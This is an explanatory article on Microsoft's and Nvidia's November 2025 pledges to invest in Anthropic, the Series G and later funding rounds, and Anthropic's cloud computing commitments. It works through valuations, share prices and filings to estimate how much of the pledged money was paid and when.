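# Microsoft and Nvidia's investment in Anthropic: the November 2025 pledge, the Series G round and the cloud contracts

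## Anthropic, its funding rounds and the terms of these deals

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It develops Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. In November 2025, two of its suppliers pledged to invest in the company, Microsoft up to $5 billion and the chip designer Nvidia up to $10 billion. At the same time, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud. Part of the pledged money arrived in February 2026, in a funding round called Series G. Nine months later, Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange.

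Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this legal form requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. (A Form S-1 is the document a company files with the US stock market regulator before it sells shares to the public.) Its customers are mostly businesses. Enterprise customers who pay by usage accounted for about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

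### Why the capital comes before the revenue

An AI developer pays to use thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a model before it can sell the result, and then pays for more computing every time the model answers a customer. It also has to reserve capacity well ahead, because data centres take years to build. But many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out.

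Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $1.60 for every dollar of sales. Anthropic therefore needed money from sources other than its customers when Microsoft and Nvidia made their pledge.

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the company profitable on the grounds that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion on hand. Given these figures, Anthropic probably did not need investors to pay its current bills in late 2026.

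EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If sales had stopped growing that autumn, a year's revenue would have fallen slightly short of that year's obligations, even before salaries. Sales were still growing fast, by 45% in that quarter alone. But the company had signed for capacity on the assumption that they would keep growing, and it can fall back on the capital it has raised if they don't.

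Four of the companies that supply this computing are also investors in Anthropic. Microsoft rents Anthropic capacity on its cloud, Azure, a network of data centres that customers use over the internet. Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which Anthropic runs part of its work, largely in data centres that other companies own. Amazon rents it capacity on Amazon Web Services, including machines with Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium. Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplies Google-designed AI chips, known as TPUs, and capacity on Google Cloud. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy Claude for their own use and sell AI products that compete with it. Forlini (2026) noted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the prospectus lists these overlapping relationships among its risks.

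### Rounds and valuations

A private company raises money in rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors, mostly at one negotiated price, and that price implies a value for the whole company. The letters only mark the order. Anthropic's recent valuations run as follows:

- **September 2025, Series F:** $13 billion raised, at a valuation of $183 billion
- **February 2026, Series G:** $30 billion raised, at $380 billion
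- **May 2026, Series H:** $65 billion raised, at $965 billion
- **November 2026, Nasdaq listing:** shares sold at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion

The Series F amount comes from GIC (2026), the Singaporean investor that co-led Series G, and the valuation comes from *Anthropic IPO*, a page by Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares. Anthropic announced the Series G figures on 12 February and the Series H figures on 28 May (both Anthropic, 2026). The $1.5 trillion figure comes from Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026).

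The valuations of the three private rounds are all post-money. A pre-money valuation is what investors judge the company to be worth before their cash goes in, and the post-money valuation adds the cash. If investors put $2 million into a bakery that they judge to be worth $8 million, the pre-money valuation is $8 million, the post-money valuation is $10 million, and they own a fifth of it. For Series G:

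- pre-money valuation = $380 billion − $30 billion = $350 billion
- share of the company sold = $30 billion ÷ $380 billion ≈ 7.9%

The same calculation gives a pre-money valuation of $170 billion and a new-investor share of 7.1% for Series F, and $900 billion and 6.7% for Series H. Dividing the amount raised by the pre-money valuation is an easy mistake, and gives 8.6% for Series G. "New investors" here means everyone who put money into the round, including some, such as GIC, that already held shares from earlier rounds.

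Existing shareholders who buy nothing in a round keep their shares but own a smaller percentage of the company, which investors call dilution. Someone who owned 10% of Anthropic just before Series G would have owned about 9.2% after it (10% × 350 ÷ 380). The stake would have been worth the same, because the company now had another $30 billion in cash.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion post-money at Series G to $900 billion pre-money at Series H, fifteen weeks later. This comparison leaves out the new cash from Series H, so it fairly measures how much investors changed their minds between the rounds. Run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, grew even faster, from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so the valuation fell from about 27 times run-rate revenue to about 21 times.

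Share prices are a poor guide to Anthropic's value across these dates. Most of the money in Series H, about $59.5 billion, bought shares at $589.01, according to Forge's list. Anthropic sold stock in November at $83, about a seventh of that price, though the company was worth far more by then. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives roughly 1.6 billion shares in May and 18 billion in November, which suggests a stock split (the company replacing each old share with several new ones). A split lowers the price per share without changing percentage stakes or the company's total value.

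### Preferred stock and convertible notes

Investors in a private round usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares, or common stock, lack. The main one is the right to be repaid first. Common stockholders come last and sometimes get nothing, according to Carta's *Startup Fundraising 101 glossary*. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for preferred stock that amounts to 10% of a company. If the company later sells for $40 million, the fund can take back its $10 million before common stockholders get anything, rather than settle for a 10% share of $4 million. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund converts its preferred stock into common stock and takes $50 million. Forge lists Anthropic's rounds with a preference of one times the money paid and one-for-one conversion into common stock. This protection was worth little in practice at a valuation of $380 billion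 and rising, but it meant that a Series G share was not quite the same as an employee's share.

The SEC (2024), the US stock market regulator, defines a convertible note as a loan to a company that can turn into a different security, typically preferred stock when the next funding round closes. If an investor lends $1 million on a note that converts at $5 a share, and the next round sells shares at $20, the note becomes 200,000 shares worth $4 million. Lenders accept the risk of investing early in exchange for the chance of such a gain.

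Series G seems to include shares converted from old notes. Nearly all the money in the round bought shares at $259.14, but Forge also lists about 2.1 million shares at $233.22, exactly 10% less, and 13.3 million at $20.93, a price that also appears in Series E, F and H. The notes probably converted on terms that the parties fixed long before. The $20.93 shares account for less than 1% of the $30 billion but about a tenth of the shares in the round. Counting all of them raises the portion of the company issued in Series G from 7.9% to about 8.7%. The 7.9% figure is what $30 billion buys at $259.14 a share, so it is still the right one for an investor who paid that price.

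Notes can also make a thriving company appear to have large losses. If the company can repay the notes only in its own shares, the debt grows when those shares rise in value. Accounting rules may require the company to record that increase as a loss, even though it pays out no cash. Mowshowitz attributes an $80 billion loss in Anthropic's filing to this effect.

### Promises to buy computing

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft include minimum commitments, which are amounts it must pay over a contract's life whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, a customer that commits to at least $10 billion over five years but uses only $7 billion worth still owes the other $3 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic's minimums total at least $276.2 billion. Anthropic can end one of these contracts only if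 the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, according to Zinner, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract for capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, over terms that run into 2029. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay far less. For this reason, Zinner warns against adding up all the announced figures and calling the total a debt.

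Companies often state the size of these deals in gigawatts instead of dollars. A gigawatt of compute is data centre capacity that draws one billion watts. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, drew one kilowatt, a gigawatt would run a million chips. In its Series H announcement, Anthropic listed agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five more from Google and the chip company Broadcom. The unit measures electricity, so a gigawatt of newer chips can do much more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, and deals with the same number of gigawatts can differ widely in price.

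### Pledge, purchase and payment

News reports use "invests" for three different events, and most confusion about the Microsoft and Nvidia money comes from mixing them up.

A **pledge** is a promise to invest money later. It often states a maximum ("up to $10 billion") but no minimum, and it may leave the date, price and conditions open. A **signed purchase** is a contract to buy a set number of shares at a set price. **Payment** happens when the sale closes and the company receives the cash and the investor receives the shares.

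A purchase and its payment can fall on different days even when a deal goes smoothly, as in Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic set the price on 18 November 2026, but the sale was to close two days later, subject to what Anthropic (2026) described as customary closing conditions. At the closing, Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers paid about $93.5 billion for the public shares and that the company received about $91.6 billion of this before fees, because some existing holders were also selling shares.

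A single agreement can combine a completed purchase with a conditional commitment. In March 2026 Google signed one under which it bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred stock and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030 if it meets certain conditions. Zinner found that Anthropic had drawn none of the second sum by 30 June. A report of a $30 billion deal could therefore be accurate even though Google had bought only about a third of that amount.

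Pledged money is also easy to count twice, because it appears once when an investor promises it and again in the round where it arrives. Anthropic said the $30 billion Series G total "includes a portion of the previously announced investments from Microsoft and NVIDIA", so adding the November pledge to the February round overstates what Anthropic raised. Series H also includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. This $15 billion matches the combined ceiling of the Microsoft and Nvidia pledges by coincidence, since the Series H figure covers cloud companies and Nvidia is a chip designer.

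If the pledge doesn't fix a price, the date of payment also matters to the investor. An investment of $5 billion buys about 1.3% of Anthropic at the Series G valuation, but about 0.5% at the Series H valuation fifteen weeks later.

Anthropic's payments to its cloud suppliers go through similar stages. A minimum commitment binds Anthropic more tightly than an "up to" pledge binds an investor, but neither is paid at signing. Sean notes that under the three cloud contracts, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

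## The November 2025 agreement

Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced their agreement on Tuesday 18 November 2025, in near-identical posts on their three websites. They also released a video of their chief executives, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, discussing the deal. Microsoft's annual developer conference was about to open, as Newsday noted, and Nvidia was due to report quarterly results the next day. Anthropic declined to comment beyond its post, according to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025).

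The post, as Anthropic (2025) published it, contains eight promises:

| Who promised | To whom | What | Firm or capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Buy Azure computing capacity | Firm: $30 billion, over no stated period |
| Anthropic | Not named, presumably Microsoft | Contract for additional capacity | Capped: up to one gigawatt |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | Use capacity built on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems | Capped: "initially" up to one gigawatt |
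| Nvidia | Anthropic | Invest in the company | Capped: up to $10 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Invest in the company | Capped: up to $5 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Keep Claude available in its Copilot products | Firm, but with no volume or end date |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Customers of Microsoft Foundry | Access to three Claude models | Firm, but with no start date |
| Nvidia and Anthropic | Each other | Work together on design and engineering | A shared goal with no target |

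Grace Blackwell was the generation of data centre systems Nvidia was selling at the time, and its successor, Vera Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026. Copilot is Microsoft's brand for AI assistants that help with office work and programming. Foundry is the service through which Microsoft sells access to AI models on Azure.

### Firm sums and ceilings

The $30 billion Azure purchase is the only fixed sum in the agreement. Anthropic "has committed to purchase" that amount, while Nvidia and Microsoft "are committing to invest up to" a combined $15 billion. The $15 billion investment reported in headlines was therefore a maximum.

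Anthropic's $30 billion Azure commitment equalled more than four years of its revenue at the October 2025 rate. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held the day after the announcement, chief financial officer Colette Kress said Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $7 billion in October, up from $1 billion at the start of the year. The companies didn't say how long Anthropic had to spend the $30 billion. Spending would average $6 billion a year over five years, or $3 billion a year over ten, so outsiders couldn't tell how heavy the commitment was until details of the signed contract came out.

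Reports also differed on how many gigawatts Anthropic had agreed to. Axios counted up to one gigawatt of Azure capacity and a similar amount on Nvidia's chips, and CNBC's *Anthropic valued in range of $350 billion following investment deal* (2025) also listed the two separately. Capital Brief's *Microsoft, Nvidia invest in Anthropic in USD30b Azure circular tech tie-up* counted a single gigawatt and treated it as part of the $30 billion.

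Capital Brief's reading is hard to reconcile with the word "additional", since the companies wrote that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity and contract for additional capacity up to one gigawatt. Counting two gigawatts is also doubtful, because the companies described Claude on Azure as "powered by NVIDIA", and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Microsoft Azure, Nvidia ink $30 billion compute pact* treats Anthropic's Nvidia chips as coming through Azure. The companies probably meant one gigawatt on top of the $30 billion, with their post describing that gigawatt once as cloud capacity and once as hardware, but the wording is too ambiguous to be sure.

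### What the companies left out

The post does not give a share price, a valuation, payment dates or a description of the shares that Nvidia and Microsoft would receive. Waters (2025) noted in *Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic AI Pact* that the companies had set no public timeline for closing the investments or deploying the full gigawatt.

Nvidia had to disclose a little more to its shareholders in its quarterly report that November. It described an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, "subject to certain closing conditions", which it didn't list, and warned that it might not complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all. Some of this is standard legal caution. But in the same passage, Nvidia described its plans for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Anthropic's main rival, as only "a letter of intent with an opportunity to invest". So the Anthropic deal was further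 along than the OpenAI one, but not yet complete.

Nvidia could easily afford its pledge. It held $60.6 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of October 2025, and had spent $12.6 billion on share buybacks in the previous three months, more than its entire pledge to Anthropic.

Most importantly, the companies didn't say whether the investments depended on the purchases. They announced the investments "as part of the partnership", which puts them in the same package as the computing deals but doesn't make one a condition of the other. Nvidia might have agreed to pay in instalments as Anthropic took delivery of its systems, or to pay in full regardless of what Anthropic bought. Nvidia wrote in the quarterly report that the timing and size of its investments would depend partly on its partners' ability to "develop and deploy AI infrastructure". This is weak evidence for the first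 arrangement, because the sentence covered all of Nvidia's strategic investments.

In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that Google and Amazon had made huge early investments "so that Anthropic, in return, used their compute", and regretted that Nvidia hadn't been in a position to do the same. He was describing his competitors' deals, and an investor can expect future business without a clause that enforces it. The November documents don't show whether there was such a clause, which matters for the charge of circular financing.

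### The reported $350 billion valuation

Most coverage took its valuation figure from CNBC, which reported that the investments had pushed Anthropic's valuation into "the range of $350 billion", up from $183 billion in September. CNBC attributed this figure to one unnamed source close to the deal, who also said that the terms of Anthropic's next funding round were still being negotiated. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025) cited another unnamed person, who said the money would be part of that round.

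Together, these reports suggest that $350 billion was the expected valuation for a round that hadn't closed. Some outlets treated it as already in effect. Semafor's *Anthropic agreement with Nvidia and Microsoft raises AI 'circularity' concerns* (2025), for example, reported that Anthropic's valuation "rose to $350 billion Tuesday". As far as the public record showed, no one had yet bought shares at that valuation.

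CNBC didn't specify whether the $350 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in January that it was the value before new investment, which matches the pre-money valuation of Series G in February. The distinction makes little difference to Microsoft and Nvidia's combined stake. If both paid in full, their $15 billion would buy about 4.3% of a company worth $350 billion after the investment, or about 3.9% of one worth $380 billion.

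At $350 billion, Anthropic was valued at 50 times its October run-rate revenue, so investors were paying for growth they expected soon. Al Jazeera's *Microsoft, Nvidia invest in Anthropic in cloud services deal* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was projecting a run rate of up to about $26 billion in 2026, which would lower the multiple to about 13. By the Series G round, three months after the November agreement, the run rate had already doubled while the pre-money valuation was unchanged, which halved the multiple.

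### Why Microsoft wanted a second model supplier

Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its for-profit business, a stake worth $135 billion, according to CNBC. The new terms loosened the tie between the two companies. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing business. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable mental work as well as people) alone or with other partners. By the time of the Anthropic announcement, OpenAI had signed a cloud deal with Amazon.

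In the video, which Nadella posted on his LinkedIn page, he presented the Anthropic deal as a way to give Microsoft's customers more choice of models. "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," he said, since Microsoft would use Claude and Anthropic would use Azure. He also took care to call OpenAI a "critical partner". Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, was blunter, telling Al Jazeera that Microsoft had "decided not to rely on one frontier model company". (A frontier model is one of the most capable available.)

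Luria's explanation fits the facts, but the October restructuring can't be the only reason for the deal. Microsoft was already using Claude in Copilot, and in the November post it promised "continuing access" there. The sums also suggest that Microsoft was hedging more than switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's $30 billion Azure order was about an eighth of OpenAI's new $250 billion order, and $5 billion of Anthropic stock would have been less than 4% of the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake.

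### Why Nvidia wanted Anthropic as a customer

Anthropic was one of the few large AI developers that did much of its work on chips from companies other than Nvidia. In October 2025, it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would bring "well over a gigawatt" of capacity online in 2026. It was also using Project Rainier, an Amazon supercomputer with roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*. Constellation Research said such deals could have left Nvidia in "a back seat over time".

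Huang called the new partnership "a dream come true for us" in the video. On the earnings call the next day, the analyst Ben Reitzes told him there was "a lot of confusion out there" about these investments and asked how Nvidia chose them. Huang answered that they all served to extend the reach of CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia also got a share of a company he expected to be very successful. By his account, Nvidia could gain from Anthropic's growth both by selling more chips and by owning stock.

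Kress and Huang told investors that Anthropic was adopting Nvidia's technology for the first time. This was an exaggeration, since Anthropic had already listed Nvidia's GPUs as one of its three chip platforms in its October announcement about TPUs. The joint post was more careful and applied "for the first time" to the "deep technology partnership", under which engineers from both companies would adapt Claude and future Nvidia chips to each other.

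Huang was more candid about the competition when he spoke to Patel five months later. He claimed that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs and Trainium, saying "It's 100% Anthropic." That can't be true, at least for TPUs, because Google runs its own models on them, but it shows how important Huang considered this one customer. He said he had once assumed AI developers could raise what they needed from venture capital firms and had failed to see that they needed suppliers' money, but was "not going to make that same mistake again."

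### Why Anthropic wanted more capacity and another sales channel

Anthropic did not write in the joint post that it was short of computing power. The evidence comes from how fast it was buying. Besides the Google and Amazon capacity, it had recently agreed to spend $50 billion on AI infrastructure with the data centre company Fluidstack, as Constellation Research noted. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said in the October announcement that the extra TPUs would help Anthropic meet "exponentially growing demand". The number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to the company had grown nearly sevenfold in twelve months. Spare capacity was scarce everywhere, at least according to Kress, who told investors that "the clouds are sold out". (Kress was selling the chips in question, so she had an interest in making that point.)

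In the video, Amodei said Anthropic would use the Azure capacity to train models, run Claude inside Microsoft's own products, and serve businesses that the two companies would sell to together. Anthropic already had more than 300,000 business customers, but joint sales offered a benefit that more chips alone couldn't, because many large companies buy their software through Microsoft. Huang remarked that a sales operation like Microsoft's "takes decades to build". Foundry would also make Claude the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds.

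### The sentence about Amazon

Anthropic's version of the post ends with a sentence that Microsoft and Nvidia left out of theirs: "Amazon remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner." Amazon Web Services had been Anthropic's primary cloud provider since 2023 and its primary training partner since 2024, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in the company. Anthropic was signalling that it would keep Amazon as a supplier while adding another.

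After the Google deal in October, an Amazon spokesperson contacted SiliconANGLE (2025) to say that AWS was still both Anthropic's primary training partner and its cloud provider. Anthropic used almost the same words when it announced more Google capacity in April 2026 and Series H in May. The wording looks like a standard reassurance that accompanies news about Amazon's competitors. None of these announcements defines "primary", so Anthropic could buy a great deal from Google and Microsoft without contradicting the claim.

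### First reactions

Much of the early commentary was about money moving in a circle, from suppliers to Anthropic and back. Semafor's *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025) described "a web of AI firms passing money around" in ways that might only appear to create value. Axios warned that more such deals could attract antitrust regulators, since the companies also compete with one another.

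Microsoft's shares fell 2.6% that Tuesday, according to Republic World's *Microsoft, Nvidia Pledge Up to $15 Billion for Anthropic*. The drop is weak evidence of how investors viewed the deal, because they were already nervous about AI spending and $5 billion was a small pledge for a company whose OpenAI stake alone was worth $135 billion.

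## How much of the pledge was paid in the February 2026 round

Anthropic announced its Series G round on 12 February 2026, twelve weeks after the Microsoft and Nvidia pledge. Two existing shareholders led the round: GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and Coatue, an American investment firm that first bought shares in 2025. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led it.

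Anthropic then named 30 other "significant investors". They include venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Accel, large fund managers such as Fidelity and BlackRock, the state-owned investors of Qatar and Singapore, and arms of Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Morgan Stanley. Neither Amazon nor Google is on the list.

Microsoft and Nvidia aren't on the list either. Anthropic mentioned them in a separate sentence after it, saying the round also included "a portion" of their previously announced investments. It gave no amount for either company and no date for the rest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported that both took part in the round. Working out how much they paid requires combining Anthropic's phrase with share prices and the two investors' own accounts.

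### What "a portion" allows

Microsoft and Nvidia could have paid at most $15 billion under the November ceilings, which would have been half of Series G. That would have bought about 3.9% of Anthropic, 2.6% for Nvidia and 1.3% for Microsoft. The 37 other investors that Anthropic named would have invested the remaining $15 billion, or about $400 million each on average.

Anthropic would hardly have written "a portion" if it had received all the promised money, so the combined payment was almost certainly below $15 billion. But the phrase covered the two pledges together, so Microsoft could have paid its full $5 billion while Nvidia paid an instalment, or the other way round. The phrase implies no minimum amount, only that each company paid something.

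The order of names in the announcement is weak evidence that Nvidia did not pay its full $10 billion in this round. GIC and Coatue come first as the lead investors, and lead investors usually negotiate the price of a round and often invest the most. Nvidia's full $10 billion would have been a third of the round, and very likely more than either GIC or Coatue invested. Nvidia could still have paid it all, since a supplier has good reasons to let someone else set the price of a customer's shares.

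### The price of the shares

The simplest explanation for the $350 billion valuation that CNBC reported in November is that it was the pre-money valuation of Series G, and that it did not change while the planned round tripled in size. But CNBC's source spoke loosely and could also have meant a valuation that already included the $15 billion, which would make the pre-money figure $335 billion. The difference is only about 4%, so on either reading Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest at close to the price that GIC and Coatue later paid.

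The share prices in Forge's records support the same conclusion. Less than $0.8 billion of the Series G money paid for the cheaper shares, probably from old notes, and the rest bought shares at $259.14. Unless Microsoft and Nvidia's combined payments fit within that smaller sum, they bought at least some of their stock at the same price as the financial investors. There is no sign that they got a large discount in exchange for computing capacity.

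### When the money moved

Nothing in the public record suggests that Microsoft or Nvidia paid any money on the day they announced the pledge in November, although some coverage, such as Axios' headline about Anthropic "landing" $15 billion, made the pledge look like a completed investment. Nvidia's investment still had closing conditions to meet, and Anthropic counted part of the money in a round that it completed in February. Either company could have paid an instalment before that round closed.

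Pre-IPO Guides' *Acquiring Anthropic Equity* (2026), a web page for prospective buyers of Anthropic shares, wrongly describes the $15 billion as separate money that came after Series G. Anyone relying on it would count the February instalment twice.

Nvidia's accounts narrow the dates only slightly, because the company reports only total purchases of private stock. Its financial year ended on 25 January 2026, eighteen days before Anthropic announced Series G. It put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds that year, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) puts the equivalent figure for the previous year at $1.5 billion.

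The $17.5 billion could include an early payment to Anthropic, but a payment at the closing of Series G would fall in the next quarter. In its annual results, published in February 2026, Nvidia listed the Anthropic investment among the deals it had "announced". That wording is consistent with an investment not yet fully paid, but companies write such lists for publicity, not to record payments.

Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for July reports net additions to its private holdings of $31.0 billion over six months, including $13.1 billion in the last three. That leaves $17.9 billion for the quarter from late January to late April, when Series G took place. This is more than enough to cover the full $10 billion, but the payment could have been much smaller, since Nvidia was finalising an investment in OpenAI at the same time and much of the $17.9 billion may have gone there.

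### What Nvidia's gains imply

Investors' recorded profits on their shares are more revealing than their purchases. Nvidia and Microsoft generally carry private stakes at cost and adjust the value when comparable shares in the same company trade at a new price. Series H set a new price of $589.01 a share in May 2026, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. That is 2.27 times the Series G price, so every $1 billion paid in February should have produced a paper gain of about $1.27 billion by the summer.

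The calculation below uses company-wide totals, so its results are inferences and not amounts that either company disclosed for Anthropic.

| | Nvidia | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Full pledge | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain if it had paid in full at the Series G price | $12.7 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Gains actually recorded | $9.1 billion on all private holdings, as of 26 July 2026 | $5.0 billion on all investments and derivatives, January to June 2026 |
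| Does the total include losses? | No | Yes |

The result for Nvidia is fairly strong. Its $9.1 billion is the total unrealised gain on private stock it still held that July, before subtracting any losses. That total would include any gain on Anthropic, which was still private. Dividing $9.1 billion by 1.27 gives a cost of about $7.1 billion, so Nvidia probably paid no more than that at the February price. It paid less if any of its other private companies had risen in value, which is very likely given how quickly AI companies' valuations were climbing.

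This limit depends on how closely Nvidia followed the Series H price when valuing its shares. Nvidia also considers the rights attached to those shares. A Series G share, for instance, carries a smaller claim to repayment than a Series H share because its buyer paid less for it. But a full $10 billion stake would fit only if Nvidia had valued its shares about 16% below the Series H price and had no gain on any other private company.

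The lack of voting rights would not obviously justify such a discount. Anthropic states on the cover of its amended prospectus that strategic business partners are the main holders of its Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. These shares otherwise carry the same rights as the ordinary Class A shares, and they generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an outsider. Those are the terms at the stock market listing in November, and the preferred stock that partners held in July may have differed more.

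The $7.1 billion limit also applies only to shares that Nvidia bought at the February price. If Nvidia had paid the rest of its pledge in Series H at $589.01 a share, those shares would have shown no gain by July. So Nvidia could have invested the full $10 billion by the summer, but it probably didn't pay all of it in Series G.

### What Microsoft's gains imply

Microsoft's accounts support a weaker version of the same argument. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $11.0 billion of net gains on investments and derivatives in the year to June 2026, and its *Form 10-Q* for December reports $6.0 billion for the first six months of that year. That leaves $5.0 billion for January to June, when Anthropic announced both Series G and Series H.

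A full $5 billion stake, bought in February and revalued at the Series H price, would have gained $6.4 billion, more than the net total for everything Microsoft owned. Investors were using the new price by then. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites Amazon's quarterly report as showing that Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock in the second quarter, and Microsoft had the same evidence of a higher price.

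This suggests that Microsoft hadn't paid in full, but its $5.0 billion is a net figure, so it could also have held a full stake and lost $1.3 billion elsewhere. Losses of that size are quite plausible, because Microsoft had to record its share of OpenAI's results. In July to September 2025, before OpenAI's restructuring produced a large one-off gain, Microsoft's net loss on investments and derivatives was $3.9 billion.

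Microsoft's balance sheet is also consistent with it having paid the whole pledge. Its equity and other investments rose from $21.2 billion at the end of December to $36.3 billion at the end of June. Net gains don't account for about $10 billion of that $15.1 billion increase, so Microsoft probably bought substantial new stakes. Little of that money can have gone to OpenAI under Microsoft's existing commitment, because Microsoft had already paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Some of the rest may well have gone to Anthropic, but the same line also includes Microsoft's other equity holdings.

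A gain on the Anthropic shares alone would be much better evidence than these totals. For example, a gain of $3.2 billion would fit shares that cost Microsoft about $2.5 billion in February, or half its pledge. Using Anthropic's valuations instead of its share prices gives slightly different figures. The $900 billion pre-money valuation of Series H was 2.37 times the $380 billion post-money valuation of Series G, so a full stake would have gained $6.8 billion, and a $3.2 billion gain would imply a cost of $2.3 billion. The share prices are the better guide because Anthropic created more shares between the two rounds, probably including those Google bought that spring, and some of the increase in the company's valuation belonged to these new shares.

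Even a gain of $3.2 billion wouldn't prove that Microsoft had paid only half. It might have bought some of its shares in February and the rest close to the Series H price, gaining little on the later purchase. Or it might have valued its stock below the Series H price. Microsoft's accountants have to judge whether two sets of shares are similar enough to compare, based on the shares' rights and who the investors are. If they had applied a 30% discount to the Series H price, a full $5 billion stake would have shown a gain of only about $3 billion.

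### Whether the rest came with Series H

Series H was the next obvious occasion for Microsoft and Nvidia to pay what they still owed. The round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier. Amazon provided $5 billion of that, and the other $10 billion could in principle include money from Microsoft.

Google is a better fit for the missing $10 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's commitment that April included $10 billion payable immediately. Anthropic's (2026) Series H announcement listed new computing deals with Amazon, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, and with SpaceX, but none with Microsoft, which also suggests that the money came from Amazon and Google. If those two supplied the whole $15 billion, Microsoft must have paid in full in February, made a separate payment, or still owed part of its pledge.

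Nvidia could have bought shares alongside the other investors in Series H. It added $13.1 billion to its private holdings between late April and late July. That could include the remaining $2.9 billion or more, but the whole $13.1 billion could also be in other companies.

Nvidia may also have paid later. At the end of July it had promised another $25 billion of equity investments, $18 billion of it due by the end of January 2027. It described the recipients as AI model makers, companies that finance infrastructure, and other private companies, and said the commitments were subject to contingencies. Any money it still owed Anthropic would be part of this total. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers the company's spending up to 25 October. Nvidia had spent $42.4 billion of that by July, which leaves $15.7 billion for the last three months.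 That amount could also include a final instalment to Anthropic.

The date of that instalment could be worth a great deal to the investors. If the November agreement fixed the share price for the whole pledge, each $1 billion that Microsoft or Nvidia paid after Series H would have bought shares worth about $2.3 billion at the new price. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to collect the money early, before its growth raised the value of the shares it had promised. If the agreement left the price open, Microsoft and Nvidia would have had a strong reason to pay early, before the shares became more expensive.

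## The contract for Azure computing capacity

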